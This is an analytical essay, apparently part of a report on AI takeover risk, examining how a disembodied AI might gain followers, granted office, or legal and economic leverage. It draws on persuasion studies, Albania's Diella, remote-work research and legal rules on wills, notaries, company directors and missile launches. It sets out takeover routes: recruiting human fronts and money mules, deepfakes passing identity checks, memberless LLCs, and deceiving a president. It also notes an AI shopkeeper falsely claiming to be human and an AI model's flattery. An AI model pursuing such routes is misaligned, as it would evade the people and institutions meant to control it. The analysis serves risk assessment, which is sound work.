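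Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, covert argument had a detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

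One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the hints affected only people who saw them, the average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

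An AI seeking followers therefore does better to argue openly, but this works only if people are willing to listen. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements reach people who never asked to see them. The researcher David Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who choose to engage with them.

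### From an opinion to a risk

Even a large change of opinion does not make someone obedient. A person whom an AI has persuaded to support a basic income has not agreed to do whatever the AI asks next.

The stakes in these studies were also tiny. Minutes after the conversation, participants privately gave away pennies that the researchers had just given them. A follower who hides a fugitive or disobeys a superior could lose a job or go to prison, and may have to act weeks after the conversation, when much of its effect has worn off. In the meantime, friends, colleagues and the police will be urging the follower not to act.

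On the other hand, an AI might need only a few converts. Suppose one person in 10,000 would take a serious risk for it. Conversations with a million people would then produce 100 helpers, but also 999,900 people who had refused, any of whom could report it. No experiment has measured the true proportion, and measuring it ethically would be hard. Repeated conversations might also build trust that a single one cannot.

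### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people have already taken an AI model's side without being asked. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from the menu. Users protested on Reddit and in a public question session with the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some missed a tool that suited their work, while others wrote as if a friend had died. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

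The protest shows that software can inspire real loyalty through conversation alone, and that loyal users can make a large company change course. This is the nearest thing so far to Weber's charismatic authority, but charismatic leaders make demands on their followers, while GPT-4o did what its users wanted and often flattered them. OpenAI had withdrawn one version that April for being too flattering. A model that began to give orders might lose the quality that had made people fond of it.

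Protesting was also easy for the users, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to please its subscribers. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them objected, but OpenAI controlled the servers and went ahead.

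### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went further than any other country towards giving an AI a public office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system that had started that January as a government chatbot. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. AP reported that Rama promised it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption."

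Diella had the title of minister but not the legal powers of one. DW reported that Diella was not on the list of ministers that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. Article 2 of the decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW concluded that this put him in control of something that does not legally exist. A human official would therefore have to issue any decision Diella reached.

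The opposition Democratic Party still announced a challenge in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. Rama presented the avatar to parliament, where it told critics that the constitution requires duty and transparency from ministers, not flesh and blood.

The people behind Diella have since attracted more attention than its work. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported in February that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government. She says she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for a minister. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director were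 put under house arrest, and Tirana Times notes that the agency answers to the prime minister.

The accusations expose a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting, raises the question of whether developers could program an AI minister to ignore some evidence of corruption. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews still wrote that Diella would eventually evaluate tenders. The next month Rama presented Diella to the UN General Assembly as an achievement, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

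### Would voters want it?

In surveys, some people favour replacing politicians with AI. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked about 2,500 Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter did. In 2021, they asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were against.

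The two European surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not show that support doubled. The second question also combined two proposals, and some people may have said yes because they wanted fewer politicians. It did not specify who would build the AI or whether voters could remove it. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT was released, when few respondents had talked to a capable AI. They suggest that distrust of politicians could make people willing to consider an AI, but not that people would obey its unwelcome decisions, such as a tax rise.

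### The argument over a handover

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. On this view, refusing to give an AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases.

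Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research groups and "ordering humans" around. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge".

Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

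Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea", Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had used the same words earlier that month about a gradual handover. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief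 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The executives publicly agree that AI should not govern, but agreeing on where a task ends and governing begins is harder. Whoever evaluates a tender decides which firms get public money, even though the work looks like a task. An official who always signs what the software recommends has handed over the decision, even if the official is still legally responsible.

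People might also let AI take charge because they think they have no choice. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, said in a lecture that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people share this view because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who did not want AI to rule but could see no alternative. Expecting AI to take charge could help bring that about, just as a coup is more likely to succeed when officers expect it to, because they back the side they think will win.

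### Granted or taken

People grant power when they know what they are handing over, could have refused, and can take it back. An AI that got a minister's signature through blackmail or forged reports would have taken power, even if the paperwork looked the same as it would for a real grant. Someone who is granted power can also go on to seize more, as Hitler did after Hindenburg appointed him chancellor.

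Granted power is the easier kind for a disembodied AI to get, because it doesn't require winning over large numbers of people. But the people who appointed the AI could change their minds and take that power away, as a tyrant can with a favourite in La Boétie's essay, unless the AI could resist removal or they had come to depend on it too heavily to remove it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a dependence of this kind, in which people no longer understand the financial and political systems that run their lives.

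Albania is far from that point. Rama created Diella's post, the decree makes him responsible for it, and the country's human ministers could carry on without Diella tomorrow.

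## What did running organisations remotely during the pandemic show?

In the spring of 2020, offices in much of the world closed to slow the spread of Covid-19, and ministers and executives had to work without meeting people in person. Organisations went on giving orders, signing contracts and moving money online. Porter and Nohria had found that a chief executive's work was mostly face to face, so the closures were an unplanned test of how much of the job would fail without in-person meetings.

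### Who could work from home

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They used survey data on what each occupation involves and ruled out, for example, occupations whose workers used email less than once a month. The jobs that could be done from home accounted for 46% of US wages and paid about 45% more on average than the rest. When they applied the method to 85 other countries, they found that poorer countries had a lower share of such jobs.

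Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* notes that just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic, and that Dingel and Neiman saw 37% as an upper bound on the share of workers who could do their jobs from home. The share working from home soon came close to that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic* (2021) reports that in May and June 2020, 46.7 million Americans, a third of those in work, had worked from home because of the pandemic at some point in the previous four weeks.

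| Share who worked from home because of the pandemic | May–June 2020 | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| Jobs the bureau classed as suitable for home working | 55% | 44% | 41% |
| Jobs the bureau classed as unsuitable | 14% | 8% | 7% |

The bureau's revised version of Dingel and Neiman's classification listed teaching as unsuitable for remote work. But 78% of teachers worked from home in May and June, although research indicates that children learn less that way. Without teachers, the share of people in unsuitable jobs who worked from home in those months would have been 9% instead of 14%. Government Technology reported that 57% of public-sector employees worked from home in May, compared with 35% of all workers. Teachers probably help to explain that difference too.

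Most people who kept working still had to do so in person. Blau, Koebe and Meyerhofer (2020), in *Who are the Essential and Frontline Workers?*, found that frontline workers had less education and lower wages than essential workers as a whole, and were more likely to be men, immigrants or members of disadvantaged minorities. Many other people could not work because their employer had closed or lost business. In May 2020, 42 million Americans told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that this had happened to them at some point in the previous four weeks.

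Writing for the research network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably depend on each other, so we can't conclude that messages alone could run 46% of the economy. Suppose a mail-order company has 40 office staff at home and 60 packers in a warehouse. If the packers stop coming in, the office staff can still answer every email, but no parcels leave the building.

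### $700 billion by videoconference

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. It met by videoconference on the evening of 2 March 2020 and backed a cut of half a percentage point. It met by videoconference again on Sunday 15 March, from 10 a.m. to 2.40 p.m. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020), the members voted nine to one to cut the rate by another percentage point, to between 0 and 0.25%. They also ordered the purchase of at least $500 billion of government bonds and at least $200 billion of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from home loans. Loretta Mester, who voted against, wanted a smaller rate cut but supported the purchases.

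The order was a few paragraphs of text telling the trading desk at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York what to buy, starting the next day. According to the minutes of a later Federal Reserve meeting, the desk went on to buy "very large quantities". The commands also moved interest rates as intended, at least at first. The half-point cut passed through fully to the rates on overnight loans, according to the March minutes.

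This is close to the strongest possible example of a few people producing an enormous effect by sending messages, but it needed hardly any physical work. The Federal Reserve keeps the accounts in which banks hold their reserves, so it can pay for bonds by adding to those balances, and the bonds are electronic records too. The voters had their authority from an act of Congress, and the New York desk had traded on the committee's orders for decades. The committee had also made decisions remotely before, including an emergency rate cut agreed by conference call in January 2008. The meetings show that people who already hold a powerful office can use it through a screen.

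The minutes also show the limits of such power. At the meeting on 2 March, participants accepted that a lower rate "would not slow the spread of infection or remedy broken supply chains". Two weeks later, the minutes recorded that mortgage lenders were struggling with steps usually done face to face.

### Meeting the target from home

The pandemic also tested longer chains of command, such as the one at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company. Twice a year the company sets goals for every level from the chief executive down, and each supervisor turns the team's goals into targets for individual employees. In March 2020 it abruptly sent everyone home but left the goals unchanged. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) followed 10,384 of its employees in India from April 2019 to August 2020, using the company's records of each person's output and data from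 software that logged when people were typing, using the mouse or in meetings.

The employees kept meeting their targets, with average output at 100.8% of target before the move and 100.3% after it. But they needed 1.6 to 2.1 more hours of active work a day, up from about five. Gibbs and colleagues estimate that output per hour fell by 8 to 19%, depending on the method. Simply dividing average output by average hours gives a fall of about 28%.

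More detailed records, covering up to 914 of the employees, show how their weeks changed:

| Average per employee | In the office | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly meetings that included the manager | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Weekly one-to-one meetings with the manager | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Weekly calls on Microsoft Teams | 0.4 | 21.5 |
| Weekly hours in uninterrupted blocks of at least two hours | 34.5 | 32.7 |
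| Colleagues contacted in the past four weeks | 18.9 | 23.4 |

Gibbs and colleagues blame the lost productivity largely on the difficulty of coordinating. They also conclude that people dealt with fewer colleagues when working from home. But the raw average number of colleagues in the table went up, so that conclusion depends on how they adjusted for trends over time.

This is a good result for a commander, because HCL's managers gave instructions through a screen and got what they asked for with very little delegation loss, though employees worked longer days. Two features of the company made this easier. It already had software that measured the work, so managers did not have to be in the office to see who was working. Its revenue also grew by more than 5% in 2020, so nobody had to carry out an order to close a department or lay off half a team. The employees who had been with HCL longest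 kept up their output best, which suggests that knowing the company helped.

### Advice, news and disagreement

People in an organisation exchange more than instructions. Longqi Yang and colleagues studied about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, they found that remote work made the company's networks more "siloed", with less discussion between different parts of the business. Employees also spent less time communicating live, for example in scheduled meetings, whereas HCL's employees spent more. Yang and colleagues thought these changes could reduce people's access to new information. They did not measure whether Microsoft's products suffered.

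In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied the feedback software engineers gave each other at a large American online retailer. Engineers there must have colleagues review their code before it goes live, and the reviewers leave written comments. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers on the teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments per program than those on split teams. When everyone began working from home in 2020, that gap shrank by 1.47 comments. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that sitting together raised feedback by 18.3%, even though the feedback was always digital.

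The comments that disappeared were disproportionately useful ones, and new and young engineers lost the most. If just one person on a team was remote, the whole team usually met on Zoom, and feedback fell even between people who still sat together. After the company called staff back for three days a week, engineers who could sit with their teams became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those on scattered teams. That is a large drop, since such bugs affect only 3.5% of programs.

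Experienced engineers wrote more code when they were away from their colleagues, because they spent less time helping them. So a company that goes remote may look healthy at first while it trains fewer people. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together continued to write better code after everyone started working from home. At least some of the success of remote work in 2020 depended on skills that people had gained in person.

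Managers had trouble with listening as well as with teaching. Interviewees in *The magic triangle between bed, office, couch* said that digital communication made it harder to give instructions, recognise reactions and get to know new colleagues. HCL's software could show a supervisor that an employee had missed a target, but not that the employee thought the target was foolish. A disembodied AI would have the same difficulty learning of objections that people chose not to put in writing.

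### Half-way back to the office

Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, tested working from home two days a week rather than full-time. Their experiment ran from August 2021 to January 2022 and covered 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Employees born on an odd-numbered day of the month could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on an even-numbered day had to come in all week. During the trial, 4.8% of those who could work at home quit, compared with 7.2% of those who could not.

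Performance reviews and promotions showed no difference between the groups over the next two years, and engineers in the hybrid group wrote as much code as those in the other group. The 395 managers who took part had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

Trip.com chose the groups by birthday, so the result is unlikely to reflect differences in who wanted to stay at home. It is weak evidence about command through screens alone, because everyone still spent three days a week in the office and employees had been with the company for 6.4 years on average. It does show that managers can underestimate how well people work out of their sight.

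Most employers that had a choice ended up with a similar mixture. According to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a monthly survey, American workers did about 26% of their full working days at home in July 2026. Over the previous year, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% split their week between home and workplace, and 62% were always on site. People with graduate degrees worked 59% of their days at home in 2020 and 33% in 2026.

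The 62% includes nurses, mechanics and others who could never have worked from home, so it does not show that remote management failed. The fall among graduates is more informative, because most of them have jobs that continued remotely in 2020. Barrero and colleagues also find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees want. Managers may misjudge what the office adds, as Trip.com's did, but the feedback that the engineers lost suggests that managers are partly right.

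### What everyone already had in March 2020

The pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings but left in place nearly everything else that makes people obey. An HCL employee who opened a message from a supervisor in April 2020 knew the supervisor, had a contract, expected a salary and was using the company's laptop. Years earlier, HCL had given the supervisor the right to set targets. Suppliers had already signed their contracts, and banks already knew their customers. Governments relaxed some rules on signing, witnessing and voting so that the usual people could keep doing these things from home.

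The episode is therefore strong evidence against one objection to the argument about AI, that nobody can direct a large organisation without being physically present. Thousands of organisations ran remotely for months. But the episode is poor evidence about how a newcomer would get into a position to direct one. If a stranger had joined HCL's video calls in April 2020 and started setting targets, the employees would have questioned his authority to do so.

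Physical work also continued only because people went in to do it. A supermarket's head office staff could plan deliveries from home, but drivers still had to transport the goods and shelf-stackers had to put them out, during an epidemic. They did this for wages and for employers they knew, and some did it because they thought the work mattered. People working remotely depended on them, much as the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank depended on a bank branch to hand over cash.

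### Firms that never had an office

Companies that have been remote from the start are a better test, because their staff cannot be relying on relationships formed in an office. Caster, a Japanese company, provides "online secretaries" who handle administration, accounts and personnel work for other businesses. It has been fully remote since it began, and in March 2025 it employed about 900 people across Japan and in 23 other countries. The staff studied in *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* (Ishikura, 2026) don't email each other and have one company-wide meeting a month. Nearly everything else happens in Slack, a workplace chat program, and clients mostly send requests by chat too.

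Caster assigns new recruits to teams in strict rotation, so nobody can choose to join the best one. This let Ishikura test whether teammates affect a secretary's productivity, measured by the number of clients handled in a month. Working with colleagues who handled many clients made no detectable difference, but Ishikura estimates that working with long-serving colleagues raised productivity by about 12% overall and 26% for the newest staff in the sample. These figures are rougher than they look, because the model estimates how closely a person's client numbers follow those of the team, and that link is stronger on experienced teams.

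Even so, the result partly answers the worry that the American engineers raise. At Caster, people seem to learn from colleagues hundreds of kilometres away, and without much talk, since the experienced teams sent fewer messages than the others. Ishikura suggests that long-serving teams know who knows what, so a newcomer's question reaches the right person quickly. However, the sample leaves out everyone's first six months, when recruits are in training, so it misses anyone who found the arrangement impossible and left early.

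GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, came closer to starting with a message between strangers. In 2012 Sid Sijbrandij, a Dutch entrepreneur, emailed Dmytro Zaporozhets, the Ukrainian programmer who had started GitLab as free software, to say he was going to build a business on it. The company has no head office. When it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in October 2021, it had well over 1,000 staff in more than 60 countries. But Sijbrandij and some of his first colleagues spent early 2015 together in California with Y Combinator, which invests in new companies and trains them, and GitLab later flew its staff to gatherings so that they could get to know each other.

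Caster and GitLab show that an organisation can recruit strangers, train them and direct them for years almost entirely in writing. This is stronger evidence than anything from 2020 that a disembodied AI could direct people, because these employees did not need to have met their boss. However, both companies sell work that people do on computers, and neither has had to direct physical work, such as building a bridge or clearing a building, through chat messages. Their recruits also joined registered companies with named directors, were paid through ordinary banks, and could sue if their wages stopped.

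## Which commands does the law still require a person to give in person?

GitLab's recruits could look up the directors of the company that hired them, because the law requires a company to have directors. Many legal acts require a human at some point, and the rules have three purposes. Some require bodily presence, so that other people can see who is acting and whether anyone is forcing them. Some require a verified identity, so that the authorities can find the person responsible afterwards. Others require a human decision-maker, who uses judgement and can take the blame. An AI cannot be bodily present, but it might borrow someone's identity or make decisions that a human then signs.

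### Bodies in the room

Under the Wills Act 1837, which still applies in England and Wales, a person making a will must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) explains that wills are a special case because people often make them without professional help, fraud and forgery are fairly common, and a court can judge a will only after its maker has died and can't explain it.

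In 2020 the UK government changed the law so that witnesses to a will could watch the signing by live video. According to its *Guidance on making wills using video-conferencing*, the witnesses still had to see the person writing the signature, not just their head and shoulders. Someone then took the same sheet of paper to the witnesses, ideally within 24 hours, and they signed it on camera while the will-maker watched. If the will-maker died before the witnesses signed, the will had no effect. The government refused to allow electronic signatures because of the risk of fraud and undue influence.

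About 14% of legal professionals involved in making wills had used video witnessing, according to the UK government (2022). The measure allowing it ended on 31 January 2024. The justice minister, Lord Bellamy, said the special circumstances behind it "no longer apply" (Legal Futures, *Government brings video-witnessing of wills to an end*). The Law Commission has since proposed allowing electronic wills, which people could witness by video call if a reliable system kept the document secure (Legal Futures, *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*).

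Witnesses to a will don't have to read it. They could stop a stranger from forging a widow's will, but not a chatbot that has spent a year persuading her to leave her house to a company it controls. A court can strike out a will made under coercion, but the Law Commission thinks coercion is too hard to prove, and ordinary persuasion is lawful.

An American notary confirms who is signing a document, such as a property deed, and that the signer is willing. The two used to have to meet face to face. Virginia began to allow notarisation by video in 2012, and more than 40 states now have permanent laws that permit it, many of them passed during or soon after the pandemic. Typically, software examines the signer's identity document and asks questions based on personal records, while a human notary sees the signer on video and keeps a recording of the call. An impostor using a deepfake like the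 one that fooled Arup's employee might pass these checks if they also had a convincing document and the right answers.

Legislatures require presence for a different reason, to stop a few members from making law for the whole body. In May 2020 the US House of Representatives let absent members authorise a colleague, by signed letter, to cast their votes and record them as present. On 23 December 2022 it passed a $1.7 trillion spending law under this rule. Of the 427 members who took part, 226 did so by proxy, so at most 201 were in the chamber, fewer than the 216 needed for a majority of the 431 members then serving. Representative Chip Roy asked how there could be a quorum, and the member in the chair replied that proxies counted toward it under the House's rules. The House dropped proxy voting the next month, when Republicans took control.

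Texas sued to block two parts of the law, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act and $20 million for a Homeland Security pilot programme. In 2024 a federal judge held that the state could challenge only the Act, and barred the government from enforcing it against Texas. The government appealed. In August 2025 Judge James Graves (2025), writing for two of the three judges on an appeals panel, held that a quorum did not require physical attendance. The full court set that decision aside and took up the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026). It ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight on 20 November 2026, according to Henderson's *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote* (2026).

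Judge Cory Wilson, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote the new one. In *State of Texas versus Todd Wallace Blanche*, Wilson (2026) relied on the Constitution's text and Congress's practice since its founding, and wrote that "'proxy presence' does not count." The government had argued that courts must accept a bill as properly passed once the presiding officers of both chambers sign it. Wilson answered that this rule settles disputes about what happened in Congress, and here nobody disputed the facts. One dissenter, Judge Catharina Haynes, thought it was not the court's place to overrule the House. The government could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

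### A face to match the passport

Banks have to know who their customers are, mainly to make money laundering harder. An American bank that opens an account for an individual collects and verifies a name, date of birth, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also identifies anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who manages it. Applicants can often complete these checks on a phone. The checks can fail, as they did in Manila, where the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had opened accounts in false names. But banks also monitor accounts after opening them, and may freeze one if its payments look odd.

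Until recently, the United Kingdom's company registrar did not check that directors existed. One filing named a director whose name was Italian for "chicken thief". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing directors had a year to do the same. Most people can do this online with an app that compares a scan of their face with their passport photograph. They then receive a personal code, which they use for every company they direct.

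These checks establish that a person exists and that the applicant is that person, but not who will decide what the company does. An AI would therefore need a human front, someone with a passport who registers as director and owner, opens the bank account, and then follows the AI's instructions or hands over the password. The front would risk prosecution, because lying to a bank about who controls an account can be a crime, but people already take such risks for modest sums. Each year British banks find tens of thousands of accounts that appear to belong to money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts.

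In British law, a "shadow director" is someone behind a company's official board whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Many of a director's duties apply to that person too. An AI is not a person in law, so it probably could not be a shadow director, though a human steering the AI might be.

### Someone has to decide

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Directors can meet by telephone or video, approve a decision by email if they all agree, and rely in good faith on reports from staff and experts. But they can't send a proxy to a board meeting, because the shareholders are entitled to each director's own judgement.

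Human directors can still give software a great deal of power. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Legally VITAL was only an observer, but the human directors agreed not to make any investment it did not support, which gave it a veto for as long as they kept to the agreement. A Delaware director who approved all of an AI's proposals without reading them would probably be breaching a duty, but a court would consider this only if someone sued. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that company law lets firms use AI on a large scale but does not make clear who is responsible when software is in effect making the decisions.

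The Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government, concluded that the president could tell a subordinate to sign with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. The office emphasised that it was not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve a bill, only the act of signing it. Its conclusion about signing relied on a very old rule of English law. In 1701, for example, a judge held that a man could authorise someone else to sign his name on a bill of exchange, and that this was the same as signing it himself. In 2011, while in France, Barack Obama became the first president to sign a bill by autopen.

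In December 2025 President Trump declared void all documents that Joe Biden's administration had signed by autopen, including pardons. Legal scholars told Jacobson (2025), in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons*, that this had no legal effect. The Constitution does not require the president to sign a pardon, or even to put it in writing. To prosecute someone Biden had pardoned, the government would have to prove that Biden had not authorised the pardon, and he says he made every decision himself. Federal prosecutors closed a criminal investigation into the autopen's use because they could not find a "legal hook", according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*. CNN (2026) reported that the Justice Department had remained interested in a possible case.

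The dispute also shows that a decision-maker may have to decide very little personally. On 17 January 2025, Biden's administration shortened 2,490 prison sentences using broad criteria instead of judging each case, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cruz (2025). If a president can approve criteria and let staff apply them to thousands of prisoners, software could presumably draw up the list too, and the president would still have granted the clemency without reading the names.

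Governments have been strictest about nuclear weapons. Since 2022, American policy has required a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control that decision. American launch procedures enforce this. The president has to prove his identity with codes from a card before the Pentagon will send an order. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control centre check the order against codes from a safe and turn their keys together, and normally a second crew has to do the same. A single officer acting for an AI could not launch anything. But the crews check only that the order is genuine, not whether the president had good reasons for it. If an AI convinced the president that an attack was under way, the order would pass their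 checks, so it matters that the policy also covers the information that reaches the president.

### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already lets software do much of what a legal person can. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. Delaware's rule about human directors applies to corporations, not LLCs. It works like this:

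1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person gives the program control of the company's affairs and resigns as a member.

The company would still be a legal person, able to own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a tenant, and the program would decide when it did so. However, an LLC without members usually has to close. Under the model law that many states have adopted, it dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern pointed out that this rule is not on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so he thought the agreement could override it. He also considered having two LLCs own each other, so that each had a member without needing a human one.

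Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that this misreads the statutes. Legislators assumed a company has people behind it, and he expected courts to interpret the rules accordingly. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern's method would work and found this alarming. Criminals would have the most to gain from a company with no human to punish, and states that compete for company registrations have little reason to tighten their rules. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

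Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have since passed laws denying legal personhood to AI and to things such as rivers or animals. These laws may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the company, not the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

Even if Bayern is right, his company would struggle to open a bank account, because the bank would ask for the name of a human who manages it, and a company without members has no one to answer. An AI with a cooperative human owner would avoid this problem and would not need an untested legal theory, though the human could betray it.

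### How much these rules would slow an AI down

| Requirement | Has it moved online since 2020? | Could one willing human satisfy it? | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses to a will in England | Only until January 2024 | No, it takes the will-maker and two witnesses | The will is invalid, but this may not emerge until after the death |
| Notarised signature in the US | Yes, in most states | Yes, with a notary who suspects nothing | An office may refuse the document, or a court may set it aside |
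| Quorum in the US House | By proxy until January 2023 | No | A court may block the law years later |
| Bank's identity check | Largely, and often before 2020 | Yes | The bank refuses to open the account |
| Identity check for UK directors | Yes | Yes | Acting as a director is an offence, but the director's acts remain valid |
| Human directors in Delaware | Boards could already meet remotely | Yes | The board's decisions are open to challenge |
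| President's approval of a bill | The autopen was already available | Only the president | A court may have to decide who approved it |
| Launch of US land-based missiles | No | No | The missiles stay in their silos |

Only two of these rules would reliably stop a command before anyone carried it out, because the bank and the missile crews check before they act. With most of the others, people may act on a defective document for years before anybody notices. Lawyers distinguish a void act, which never had legal effect, from a voidable one, which has effect until someone has it set aside. The two can look the same at first, because a builder who receives a signed contract will start work in either case.

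The appeals court ruled on the spending law of December 2022 almost four years after the vote, and its decision blocks one part of the law in one state. By then the government had presumably spent most of the $1.7 trillion. A lawsuit that might take four years would matter little to an AI that needed a warehouse for a month, but an AI that needed it for decades would have to get the paperwork right. Courts may also become more forgiving of formal mistakes. The Law Commission wants judges to be able to uphold a will that breaks the formal rules if its maker's wishes were clear, as judges in Canada, Australia and New Zealand already can.

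For ordinary business, then, the law requires the AI to find a front, a person who will lend a name and a face. This obstacle becomes more serious as the AI needs more fronts. Suppose each front has a 5% chance in any year of getting caught, talking to the police or running off with the money, independently of the others. The chance that all of them last the year is 95% with one front, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty. The AI could use fewer fronts by having one person direct dozens of companies. But the British register lists a director's companies together under the director's name, so an investigator suspicious of one company could quickly find the others.

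## Could an AI with only digital channels hold strategic leverage?

Strategic leverage is the ability to change what large organisations or states do, even when they resist. An AI with one person willing to act as its front could get a company, a bank account and a lease, but these fall far short of that. Nobody has yet seen an AI exercise strategic leverage, and the closest evidence comes from small businesses whose owners let AI agents manage them.

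### AI agents as shopkeepers

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, built the system and stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, called Claudius, at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Newer models and better software improved its results. By December it also had machines in New York and London and rarely lost money in any week. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before answering customers.

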